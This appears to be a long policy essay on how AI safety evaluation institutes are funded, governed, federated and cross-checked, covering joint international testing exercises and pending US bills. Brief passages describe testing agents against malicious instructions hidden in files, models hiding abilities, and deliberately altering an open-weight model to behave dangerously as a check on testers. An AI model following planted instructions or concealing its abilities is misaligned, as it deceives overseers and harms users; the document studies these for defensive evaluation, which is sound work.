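But big firms with reputations to protect can be lenient too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two American credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The accord has only six clients, so an AI auditor that lost one could lose a large part of its income from this work.

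The accord will still produce some information that AISI and CAISSI cannot easily obtain. An auditor inside a company could check whether staff follow the company's own safety rules, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model. For the auditors' reports to be credible, someone the companies neither choose nor pay will need to repeat a sample of the checks. CAISSI could do this for model tests, but it would need access to the same versions the auditors saw.

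## One central institute or a federation of institutes

A government that wants a second tester to catch the first one's mistakes can build one central institute with several teams, or fund a federation of self-governing bodies that share the work under common rules. Evidence from ordinary science mostly favours spreading money across many small teams, but AI testing is a harder case because it needs expensive secure computing and the cooperation of a few companies. Members of the international network of institutes have tested the same AI models together, and their first exercise exposed a mistake that an institute working alone might have published.

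### What each model does to an agenda

A central institute can gather specialists who are too scarce to staff several bodies. It also pays only once for secure computing and the people who guard it, which cost about the same whatever the institute's size. If these cost each institute £10 million a year (an invented figure), one institute with £60 million would have £50 million left for research, while three with £20 million each would have £30 million left in total.

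A single institute also has more bargaining power. A company may be more willing to give an unreleased model to one well-protected body than to six, since every extra copy is another chance of a leak. The company also cannot favour the most agreeable tester if there is only one.

A central institute's weakness is that one person's judgement decides the whole programme. If the director thinks that models are unlikely to deceive their testers, nobody there may study the question. One order can also stop everything. The White House's reported instruction to the American centre stopped most of its reviews of particular models.

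In a federation, a researcher whose idea one member rejects can take it to another. But several members may crowd into a fashionable subject such as cyber-attacks, while each assumes that another is covering a dull one. They can prevent this by dividing up the subjects, but then each subject has only one tester, as it would under a central institute. A federation therefore has to choose, subject by subject, between covering more subjects and having members check each other's work.

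### Does science do better when money is spread out?

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) give the fullest review of this question in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, having screened more than 3,500 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that larger grants brought diminishing returns, or none at all beyond a certain size.

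If £1 million produces ten good papers in one laboratory and £2 million produces 16, two laboratories with £1 million each would produce 20 between them. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, found similar diminishing returns among about 12,700 researchers in Quebec. The best-funded researchers did not stand out for their output or citations.

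Concentration may also narrow the choice of subjects. Madsen and Aagaard's study of Danish grants, *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, reports that some people see concentration as a way to focus investment, while others fear that it leads to less diverse research and more conservative topics. Aagaard's policy brief *Quality criteria and concentration of research funding* (2019) argues that ideas about quality can drive concentration. If every funder defines good research the same way, they will all pick the same people, and having many funders will not produce much variety.

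These findings apply only partly to AI safety institutes, because they concern academics, most of whom can do something useful with a modest grant. An institute that cannot afford secure computing, or that no company trusts, may be unable to test an unreleased model at all. Returns could therefore rise steeply until an institute reaches some minimum size, and diminish only after that. Nobody has measured that minimum, and it is probably much lower for studying open-weight models.

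### Small teams inside larger organisations

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019) compares small and large teams across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. It measures disruption by whether later work cites a paper alone or together with its sources. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The score is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. A high score means the paper has largely replaced what came before.

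Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The difference mostly remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it probably does not exist just because adventurous scientists prefer small groups. But the measure of disruption is flawed, because a paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its sources, which lowers its score even if its idea is just as new.

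A central institute can also work in small teams. With 300 staff, it can run 50 teams of six. In *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*, Thomas Heinze and colleagues (2009) found that small groups did much of the highly creative work they studied in nanotechnology and human genetics, but these groups had stable funding and easy access to people with other technical skills. A small team inside a well-equipped institute could have both.

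J. Rogers Hollingsworth's research points more towards small organisations. He studied nearly 300 major discoveries in twentieth-century biomedicine and the organisations behind them. Those that made several discoveries tended to be fairly small, with scientists from different fields who often talked to one another. His leading example was New York's Rockefeller Institute. As organisations grew and split into departments, these conversations became rarer and managers had more to coordinate.

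Hollingsworth and Heinze both began with successful research, so their work cannot show how many small, well-funded organisations whose researchers interacted often discovered nothing. It is better evidence of how breakthroughs happen than of how often a given structure will produce one. It still gives a central institute a reason not to separate its engineers, biologists and psychologists into departments that rarely meet.

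### When less communication helps

Institutes may have reason not to share every result at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that doing so can make a community less reliable. In his model, scientists choose between a familiar method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever currently looks better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

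Suppose that the familiar method works half the time and the new one works 60% of the time. In ten trials, there is still a 17% chance that the new method will succeed four times or fewer and look worse than the old one. If all the scientists see that unlucky result and believe it, they go back to the old method, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If they stand in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the others carry on with the new method, and there is time for more data to show that it is better. In Zollman's simulations, rings reached the right answer more often than groups in which everyone heard everything, but they took longer.

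Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a real example. A large 1954 study of stomach tissue found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. If fewer people had read the 1954 study, more researchers might have kept looking for bacteria.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied to Zollman in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by running his model with many other settings. They found that poor communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, little data in each round and only a small difference between the methods. Otherwise full communication was about as reliable and faster. In the example above, running 100 trials instead of ten lowers the chance that the better method looks worse to below 2%, which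 leaves few misleading results for poor communication to protect against.

The reply weakens any general argument for keeping institutes apart. For a standard test, which an institute can run thousands of times, members should share results straight away. Early research on whether models hide their abilities is closer to Zollman's hard case, because few teams work on it and each experiment is noisy. Even there, a ministry could preserve variety without restricting communication, by asking a few teams to keep going for a fixed period after a disappointing result elsewhere.

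### Three testers who miss the same danger

Suppose three institutes test a model with a dangerous ability, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose that half the time they share one method, so they succeed or fail together. The chance that all three miss it rises to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7%, or about 16%. The table extends the calculation.

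| Number of testers | Independent errors | One shared method, half the time | One shared method, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 15% | 30% |

Adding seven more institutes to the three would barely help if they used the shared method as often. A second method would help much more. One central institute with two teams whose errors were independent would miss the danger 9% of the time, compared with 16% for the three partly similar institutes. Separate organisations therefore help only if their methods differ, and a central institute can use different methods too. But a central institute cannot easily protect its findings from its own management, since a director who wanted to suppress an unwelcome finding could overrule both teams.

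Different institutes can make the same errors for reasons that are hard to see from outside. They may use the same public benchmark or software, or employ people who trained at the same company. A developer may also give every tester the same restricted early version of a model.

Extra testers also raise more false alarms. If each of three independent testers has a 5% chance of reporting a danger that does not exist, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. A government that acts on any single warning needs a way to recheck it quickly.

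### Five ways to share the work

France, Canada, Japan, India and the European Union all divide responsibility for AI safety, but in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who sets the topics | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| France: INESIA | Four public bodies, under two government offices | Mainly the four bodies, from their own budgets |
| Canada: institute with research partners | Government for some projects, researchers for others | Federal government |
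| Japan: cross-ministry institute | Ministries and agencies together | Mainly the host agency, which the economy ministry funds |
| India: hub and spokes | IT ministry picks themes; universities and others propose projects | IT ministry's AI programme |
| EU: AI Office and national authorities | EU law, then the European Commission or each country | EU budget for the office, national budgets for the authorities |

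INESIA is the loosest of these. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, INESIA has no legal personality, so the French government did not create a new organisation. INESIA joins Inria, the national computer science institute, with the national testing laboratory (LNE), the cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and a centre of expertise on digital regulation (PEReN). A directorate of the economy ministry and the office that coordinates national security for the prime minister oversee it.

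This was quick and cheap to set up, and each member brings its own methods. But a body with no legal existence cannot hire staff or sign a contract with an AI company in its own name, and a member that loses interest can do less. New money may also go to a member instead of the federation. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria runs it in its own role as an agency for digital research programmes, with money from the state's France 2030 investment plan.

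The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute divides its research between the National Research Council, a government laboratory that carries out projects the government directs, and CIFAR, a research charity that runs a programme in which academics propose the questions. The split resembles Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate easily measured work from exploration. The arrangement gives academics some protection from changes in ministerial priorities, although the government funds both halves and could cut either.

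Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The Cabinet Office and other ministries, from defence to education, jointly oversee its direction, and public research institutes lend expertise. This shared oversight should help findings reach every ministry that uses AI. It may also make the institute more cautious, because ministries would have a say in whether it studies topics that embarrass them.

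India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a "hub and spoke" institute in January 2025, in which a hub coordinates research by universities, companies and other partners. The approach suits a country with many strong technical universities and few specialists in testing frontier models. The government gave its "safe and trusted AI" programme only about ₹20 crore (roughly US$2.4 million), or 0.2% of its whole AI mission. An earlier round of projects covered bias, privacy and ways to make a model forget data. Bias is no longer a named topic at AISI, so India's choice shows how different national agendas can keep research on a subject going.

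Of the five divisions of labour, only the EU's rests on legal enforcement powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models and impose fines, so unlike AISI it does not depend on their goodwill. National authorities supervise most other AI products. Some risks could go unsupervised where the two remits meet, for example if a general-purpose model is harmless alone but dangerous inside a medical device. The law requires the AI Office and national authorities to cooperate, but each has its own budget and reasons to leave a difficult case to the other.

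### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a looser federation still. It has no power over its members' agendas, and each government pays for its own institute. The UK government said that dropping "safety" from the network's name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States, two of the three countries that led the network's first tests, had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name may have made it easier for both to stay involved, though the governments did not give that reason.

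The name also fits what the members have agreed on, which is how to test rather than which risks to test for. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, that others should be able to repeat it, and that reports should state their uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible a standard report should be, and they left open what evaluators should study first.

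The members completed their first joint guidance in July 2026, building on a document from NIST. They plan to turn next to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Common guidance makes results easier to compare and helps newer institutes avoid known mistakes. It can also spread an unnoticed flaw in the shared method to every institute.

### What happened when institutes tested the same model

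The network has published three joint exercises. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the institutes chose well-known benchmarks to study the testing process, not the model. The table shows two of the results as percentages.

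| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (correct answers) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1, a combined accuracy score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The maths scores differed because the institutes set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. A correct solution could therefore be marked wrong. The three teams found the cause by sharing code and records of the model's answers, and Singapore's score rose. Its first score implied an error rate of 10.1%, more than two and a half times the corrected 3.8%. An institute working alone would have had no other score to alert it to the problem.

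The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team spent extra time writing detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Each score was accurate for its method. Basic instructions might better predict everyday use of an ordinary product, but the American approach is more useful for testing a dangerous ability, since a determined attacker would also spend time getting the best out of the model.

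The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safety in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has chapters on languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests, and native speakers at the other institutes helped judge the answers.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. For instance, agents had to refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions hidden in files. The larger of the two models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller in about 23%, far below the best results for ordinary conversation in the second exercise. Each model ran only once in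 each language, so small differences mean little.

The institutes also had two other AI models mark the agents' behaviour, and compared the marks with those of human reviewers. The AI judges disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually more lenient. Adding more institutes to a federation would not correct this leniency if they all relied on the same AI judge.

France's institute found a weakness in the common method, which required the judges to work out what kind of risk each task involved before marking it, although the testers already knew. It wrote simpler instructions and reran the whole test on a model it hosted itself. Korea varied other settings and found that larger models were generally safer, with one unexplained exception. These small experiments show how a member can improve a shared test if it is able to run one.

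AISI led the other strand, on hacking tasks, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute. The three varied the length and number of attempts, the tools and the instructions. Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the computing allowance for each attempt produced almost no extra successes, but the choice of benchmark mattered a great deal.

The strand had three testers, but their results were not fully independent. All three used the same two benchmarks and the same two models, and they ran the harder benchmark on software written by the American centre, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. A bug in that software could have skewed all three sets of results.

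The two accounts of the exercise differ on one result. Raising a setting that controls randomness lowered the success rate of only one model. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E and give a likely cause, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, names Model F. The summary probably swapped the labels. The error is minor, and a reader could find it because the institutes published both accounts.

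### Who ran the tests

Members of a joint exercise do not necessarily have an equal say. In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded each member's role in all three exercises. They distinguished the power to design a test from control over the computing and model access needed to run it. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

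Two members, Kenya and Canada, had no documented model runs. In the second exercise, Kenya's staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought a local concern into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, using its own scoring rules.

Canada is a rich country, so money alone cannot explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents do not show whether either country chose its role. Translation and marking were a sensible use of Kenyan and Canadian speakers' time. Running the tests centrally made the results easier to compare, but it also meant that most members could not check whether Singapore's setup contained an error like the one in the first exercise.

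The AI judges agreed least with human reviewers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, so no Indian institute took part in testing Telugu or Hindi. This division of work meant that the people most likely to notice a problem had little control over the test. The evidence does not show that it caused the poor results, since AI models often do worse in languages with less training data.

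Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and rated only two highly independent, both of which controlled their own design and resources. The link between control and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, the recommendation would also reduce shared errors, which gives the leading institutes a reason to accept it. The UK and Canada took a small step in this direction in October 2026, when they agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

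### Lessons from measurement laboratories

National measurement laboratories have compared results for much longer. Under an arrangement they signed in 1999, one laboratory typically coordinates a comparison and sends the same object, such as a metal weight, to the others in turn. Each reports its measurement and uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The coordinator then calculates a reference value and publishes how far each result was from it. If a result looks odd, the coordinator may ask that laboratory to check its arithmetic, but does not say whether the figure is too high or too low.

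In the AI institutes' first exercise, by contrast, teams met every week, shared their code and corrected a score after seeing each other's results. This was the right way to learn, and the institutes published both the original and the corrected score. But their final agreement is weak evidence that each could have reached the right answer alone. The institutes suggested registering their methods in advance for future exercises, which would bring them closer to the laboratories' practice.

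The laboratories also deliberately vary their methods. Before scientists redefined the kilogram in 2019, the responsible committee asked for at least three independent experiments that agreed closely. These had to include two quite different techniques, one using an electromagnetic balance and the other counting atoms in a silicon crystal.

AI testers cannot copy every method that measurement laboratories use to compare results. A metal weight barely changes between laboratories, but a company can update a model overnight, so comparisons work best with open-weight models or a frozen version. An average is also a poor reference value for a dangerous ability, because weak instructions or a software bug will usually make a model look less capable than it is. The three reading scores average about 78%, but the highest is nearly 83%. Unless the highest score comes from a mistake, it is the better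 guide to what an attacker could achieve.

Comparisons also need reports that describe tests in the same way. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's text commits them to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and creating a public repository. It also says that the network can help make methods and results more comparable.

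Some governments want to add a central body to the federation. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body could test models for countries that cannot afford to, and companies would find it harder to refuse its requests than those of a small institute. But it would also be another place where an error or a political bargain could affect every country, so it would be safer as an addition to national institutes than as a replacement.

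Only four of the network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed even the more modest promise made in Paris. The United States and Singapore, which ran two of the three sets of tests in the first joint exercise, did not.

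## Designing the funding and governance of an AI evaluation institute

Nobody has compared ways of funding an AI safety institute, so anyone designing one has to borrow from research on universities, grants and auditors. That research supports steady funding, some protected room for exploratory research and regular outside review. It offers little guidance on how much funding to provide or how much control ministers should keep. A US House bill would write the American centre into law but would not give its director job security or require the centre to publish. In Britain, people who want a stronger AISI disagree about whether it should become a regulator.

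### What carries over from public science

The findings about how people respond to rewards are the ones that carry over best to a testing institute. Holmström and Milgrom's argument requires only that staff know what their funder counts and that the counted work compete with other work for their time. Both conditions can easily hold at such an institute, even if its targets carry as little money as Norway's publication points did.

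The findings about competition apply poorly to AISI. A university earns money from students, charities, companies and several public funders, so it can offset a loss from one source with a gain from another. AISI has one main customer, the British government, which also runs it. It has few peers, and ranking it against foreign institutes would confuse the quality of its work with differences in budget and access to models.

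Secrecy weakens the usual way of catching mistakes. Scientists can repeat a published experiment, but an institute cannot publish instructions for making a pathogen or the questions in a test it wants to reuse. The Indian audit trial is a better guide here than research on universities. Its checkers relied on access to the factories rather than published data, and a second team with security clearance could similarly repeat a secret AI test.

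Review periods from biology are hard to apply to AI because AI changes so quickly. Howard Hughes investigators began to outperform similar scientists only after four or five years, by which time an evaluation of a particular AI model would be long out of date. But research on general methods, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, may take years. An institute probably needs short reviews for its routine tests and longer ones for its research.

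The hardest difference to deal with is that a good institute may find no danger. Suppose one in ten new models has a certain dangerous ability and an institute tests ten models a year. A careful institute that detects the ability 90% of the time would report no danger in 39% of years, while a careless one that detects it half the time would do so in 60% of years. A government that received no warnings for a year would have little idea which kind of institute it was funding.

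Counting warnings is therefore a poor way to judge an institute, and rewarding them would encourage false alarms. A better check would be for a separate team to alter an open-weight model so that it behaved dangerously in certain situations, then include it among the models the institute tests. The government would then know what the institute ought to find. Preparing these tests would take skilled staff away from other work, and testers might recognise a planted problem more easily than a real one.

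### A payment rule that discourages exploration

Suppose a government pays an institute £1.5 million for each routine test. A test costs the institute £1 million and is worth £1.2 million to the public. An exploratory project also costs £1 million but earns no fee. It has a one-in-ten chance of producing a finding worth £20 million, so it is worth £2 million on average.

The institute gains £0.5 million from each test and loses £1 million on each exploratory project. But the exploratory project is better for the public, with an average net benefit of £1 million compared with £0.2 million for the test. If staff have time for only one, choosing the exploratory project leaves the institute £1.5 million worse off than running the test.

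The table shows three ways to pay an institute that can complete ten projects a year at a total cost of £10 million.

| Payment rule | Likely work | Government pays | Average value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.5 million per test | 10 tests | £15 million | £12 million |
| Core grant of £10 million | Up to the director; for example, 5 tests and 5 exploratory projects | £10 million | £16 million |
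| £1.5 million per test, plus £3 million for 3 compulsory exploratory projects | 7 tests and 3 exploratory projects | £13.5 million | £14.4 million |

The core grant removes the financial penalty for exploring but adds no financial reward for it. A director who worries about missing a dangerous model could still choose ten tests, which would give the public £12 million of value. Ten exploratory projects would produce £20 million on average, but with a 35% chance of finding nothing.

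The protected share guarantees some exploration under any director. It has to be compulsory because £1 million only covers the cost of an exploratory project, while a test earns a profit. An institute that could decline the extra money would earn more by running more tests. Cutting the fee for a test to £1 million would remove this incentive, and the government would get the same mix of work for £10 million.

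A prize for useful findings could also work in principle. To match the profit on a test, it would have to be £15 million, since a one-in-ten chance of £15 million is worth £1.5 million on average. But someone would have to decide which findings deserved it, and an institute with three exploratory projects would win nothing 73% of the time, which is too unreliable for a public body that has to pay salaries.

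The case for exploration depends on the chance of a finding, which nobody knows in advance. If it fell below 6%, the money would be better spent on tests. The example also treats every test as equally valuable, but the first test of a powerful new model is probably worth far more than the tenth test of an old one. A sensible institute would do the most important tests first, then decide how to divide the rest of its time.

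### Core money for several years

An institute can plan research and keep specialists more easily if it knows its budget several years ahead. In American biology, an interruption in funding made laboratory staff 40% more likely to stop working in the United States. The Howard Hughes results also suggest that secure funding helps, although it may not fully explain them.

One approach is a rolling budget. Each year the government would confirm the institute's funding for the third year ahead, so any cut would take effect only after two years' notice. If the institute costs £80 million a year, the government could have to spend £160 million on a body that ministers no longer want. A new government could reasonably object to paying for its predecessor's mistakes. It could also break the promise, because one Parliament cannot bind the next.

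Stable funding also protects poor work. A serious outside review after about five years would reduce this risk, particularly if the reviewers looked at the projects the institute had abandoned as well as its findings. Guaranteeing a year or two of funding to wind down if the reviewers recommended closure would give staff less reason to avoid risky projects.

In the United States, the main proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. According to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. This would only permit the funding, and Congress would still have to vote to provide it each year. The annual sum is also lower than the $28 million that NIST would spend on the centre in 2027 under the administration's request.

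The bill would expire five years after becoming law. If it passed at the end of 2026, it would expire about three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorises money. An expiry date forces Congress to review the centre, but it could also make specialists reluctant to join in the fourth year.

The centre's current funding is even less stable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The centre has no fee income to repay the loan, so it would probably have to use money that Congress meant for future work.

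### A protected share for exploration

No study shows what share of an institute's budget should go to exploration. Fraunhofer's core grant is roughly 30% of its contract research budget, but nobody has compared that share with 10% or 50%. An institute could start by setting aside a fifth or a third of its research budget for exploration and change the share after a few years.

How managers choose projects may matter as much as the amount of funding. European review panels and staff at the US National Science Foundation were free to back unusual work but were still cautious about it. An institute could avoid this by giving several senior researchers a small budget each, which they would have to spend on exploration but could spend without a committee's approval.

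Staff will be tempted to label slightly modified tests "exploratory", which would turn the protected share into a second testing budget. As a safeguard, the institute could require each project to start with a question that no existing test can answer. Outside researchers could check a sample of these questions, though some of these researchers would need security clearance.

Protecting a share of staff time would also make it harder for the institute to respond to an emergency. If three powerful models came out in the same month, protected staff could not simply switch to testing them. The director could have the power to borrow them for a limited period and give the time back later. But an institute that tests frontier models may have an emergency every month, and a director who used the power each time would end the protection.

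Congress has instead tried to name research topics in law. At a House Science Committee meeting on the Obernolte bill, members added research on how to explain a model's behaviour and an assessment of AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a rival bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would require the centre to support research on risks "across several timescales".

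These clauses would make it harder for officials to call a subject outside the centre's remit. They would not set aside money or staff for it, so a director short of both could do only the minimum. They also protect only risks that members of Congress have already heard of. The Lieu bill partly deals with this last problem by creating a consortium of researchers, companies and civil society groups to look for gaps in the centre's work.

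### Company money in a common pool

AI companies could pay for part of the testing, as drug companies do in the United States. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper drawing on people from industry, universities and civil society, found a "strong case for exploring industry contributions" to testing and monitoring.

Pooling the money would make the institute less dependent on any one company. Suppose five companies each pay an institute £12 million a year under separate contracts. Any one of them could cut the £60 million budget by a fifth by cancelling its contract. If the law instead required all five to pay into a fund, and a public body divided the money, no company could punish the institute by withdrawing. The Indian trial's central fund is some evidence for this approach, although the trial also changed several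 other things.

The contributions should be in cash, because model credits would tie the institute to particular companies.

A levy also needs a rule for deciding who pays. Charging by sales would be fairly simple but could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Charging by the number of models tested would give companies a reason to submit fewer for testing. A fixed charge for every developer above a certain size would avoid this, but companies would lobby over the size limit.

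Even with a levy, companies could jointly press for a smaller one or for faster tests in return for their money. The fees that American drug companies pay their regulator came with deadlines that may have harmed some of its decisions. The finance ministry might also cut the institute's public funding by the amount that companies paid, leaving the institute with no more money than before and a group of paying companies to deal with. Britain might face trouble from Washington too, because nearly all the companies that would pay the most are American.

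For these reasons, it is safer for taxpayers to fund the core of an institute. A levy makes more sense for tests whose number grows with the industry, or for paying outside auditors whom the companies would otherwise hire themselves.

### Publication by default

A useful publication rule has to cover delays and rewriting as well as outright bans on publication. It might require the institute to publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days of finishing it, under the names of the scientists who did the work.

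The exception for security could be narrow. An official who wanted to withhold a passage would have to identify it and explain in writing how it could help an attacker. The institute would still publish the general finding, and the decision to withhold would lapse after a year unless the official renewed it. An annual count of withheld passages would let Parliament or Congress notice a sudden rise.

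Security officials could object that details that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an attacker might combine a model's score in one report with a description of its safeguards in another. Companies might also share less if they expected publication. These are good reasons to give officials time to read a report, and companies time to fix a flaw, before publication. But officials may classify whatever embarrasses them, and a written rule can expose this but not prevent it.

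The Obernolte bill is much weaker. It would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", subject to NIST's normal internal review. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reviews of models. If this clause had been law then, the director could have cited a legal power to publish, but the commerce secretary could have replaced the director with someone who chose not to publish.

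Under the same bill, the centre could not publish information it obtained from a company without that company's consent. It is unclear whether this would cover the centre's own results from testing an unreleased model. If it did, a company could block publication of any unwelcome finding from such a test, while the centre could publish freely on models that anyone can download. The clause would then add to the pressure on the centre to report mainly on Chinese open-weight models. A sentence limiting the consent rule to trade secrets and documents would solve much of the problem.

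The Lieu bill would protect staff better by giving them and members of the public a confidential, anonymous way to report breaches of scientific integrity rules. Anonymous reports can be malicious or wrong, so someone would have to investigate them. Such reports would still have been useful in 2026, when the public learned about the centre's difficulties largely from unnamed sources in the press.

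### Appointing and removing a director

Hanretty and Koop's findings on regulators support giving an institute's director legal protection, most simply through a fixed term of about five years. Ministers would appoint the director from a list drawn up by a panel that included outside scientists, and could dismiss the director only for serious misconduct or failure to do the job. They would have to give the legislature their reasons for any dismissal.

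The American centre lacks such protection, and the Obernolte bill would not provide it. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director with suitable experience within three months but could remove that person at any time. Under the Lieu bill, the director of NIST would run the centre or choose someone else to run it. This arrangement might give the centre some distance from the White House if NIST's director were independent-minded, but the director would also have a much larger agency to protect.

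A fixed term might not have protected Collin Burns, whom the government replaced as head of the centre in April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, so a rule that protected directors only after they took office might not have applied to him. A public selection process would have made the change of mind harder, because the panel could have asked why the department had rejected its candidate.

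Legal protection from dismissal fails if a government is willing to ignore it. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse in an agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving that notice. Future institute directors could also face arguments that the president has a constitutional right to dismiss them.

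A fixed term could also leave an institute with a poor director, because the field changes so fast that an excellent choice in 2027 might be out of touch by 2030. A three-year term with one possible renewal would reduce the damage but would give the director a reason to please ministers as renewal approached. A single five-year term seems better for independence, provided ministers can act on a bad outside review.

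### A second, independent tester

A second tester could check a sample of the institute's work at a reasonable price. If the institute ran 30 tests a year at £1 million each, repeating a fifth of them, the share that the Indian researchers used, would cost about £6 million. If three of the 30 tests were badly flawed, a random sample of six would include at least one of them about half the time. Over three years with the same rate of mistakes, the chance would rise to 88%.

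The second team would need the same model versions. Each additional copy increases the risk of a leak, and a company that gives early access voluntarily may refuse to deal with two bodies. The team would also need some methods of its own, because if it copied the first team's software, it could repeat the same error and make a wrong result look more reliable.

A foreign institute could be the second tester. The Obernolte bill would allow the American centre to share information and exchange staff with similar bodies in friendly countries. Working together this way costs little, and it helped when Singapore corrected a maths score after comparing results with Britain and the United States. But the White House's request in September 2026 that American companies keep new models from AISI showed how quickly such cooperation can break down. A domestic university or national measurement laboratory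 would be more reliable.

Some American lawmakers have proposed using private auditors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a draft called the Great American AI Act would have the centre license "independent verification organizations" and require large developers to hire one. The auditors would have access to company materials and report to the centre. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent audits and would vary its requirements by developer size.

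Licensing improves on the present voluntary accord because the centre could refuse or withdraw a careless auditor's licence. Developers would still choose which licensed auditor to hire, and could look for the most lenient one. Assigning auditors at random would fix this at little extra cost. Inspecting auditors may also leave the centre less time to find new risks, unless Congress funds both.

The draft includes a $1 million penalty for each violation, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to its "aggressive auditing regime" and demands for data. Some of these objections are self-interested, but an auditor with access to a company's most valuable secrets is a security risk, so companies would have a stronger case against several auditors than against one.

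### Where the American bills stand

The House Science Committee approved the Obernolte bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, the latest step listed in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| Proposal | Money for the centre | Where it would sit | Role towards companies | Stage |
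|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | NIST | Voluntary tests, no regulatory power | Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act (Lieu) | $10 million for 2027 | NIST | No power to demand data | Draft text dated April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | $100 million a year, 2027–29 | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Licenses the auditors of large developers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

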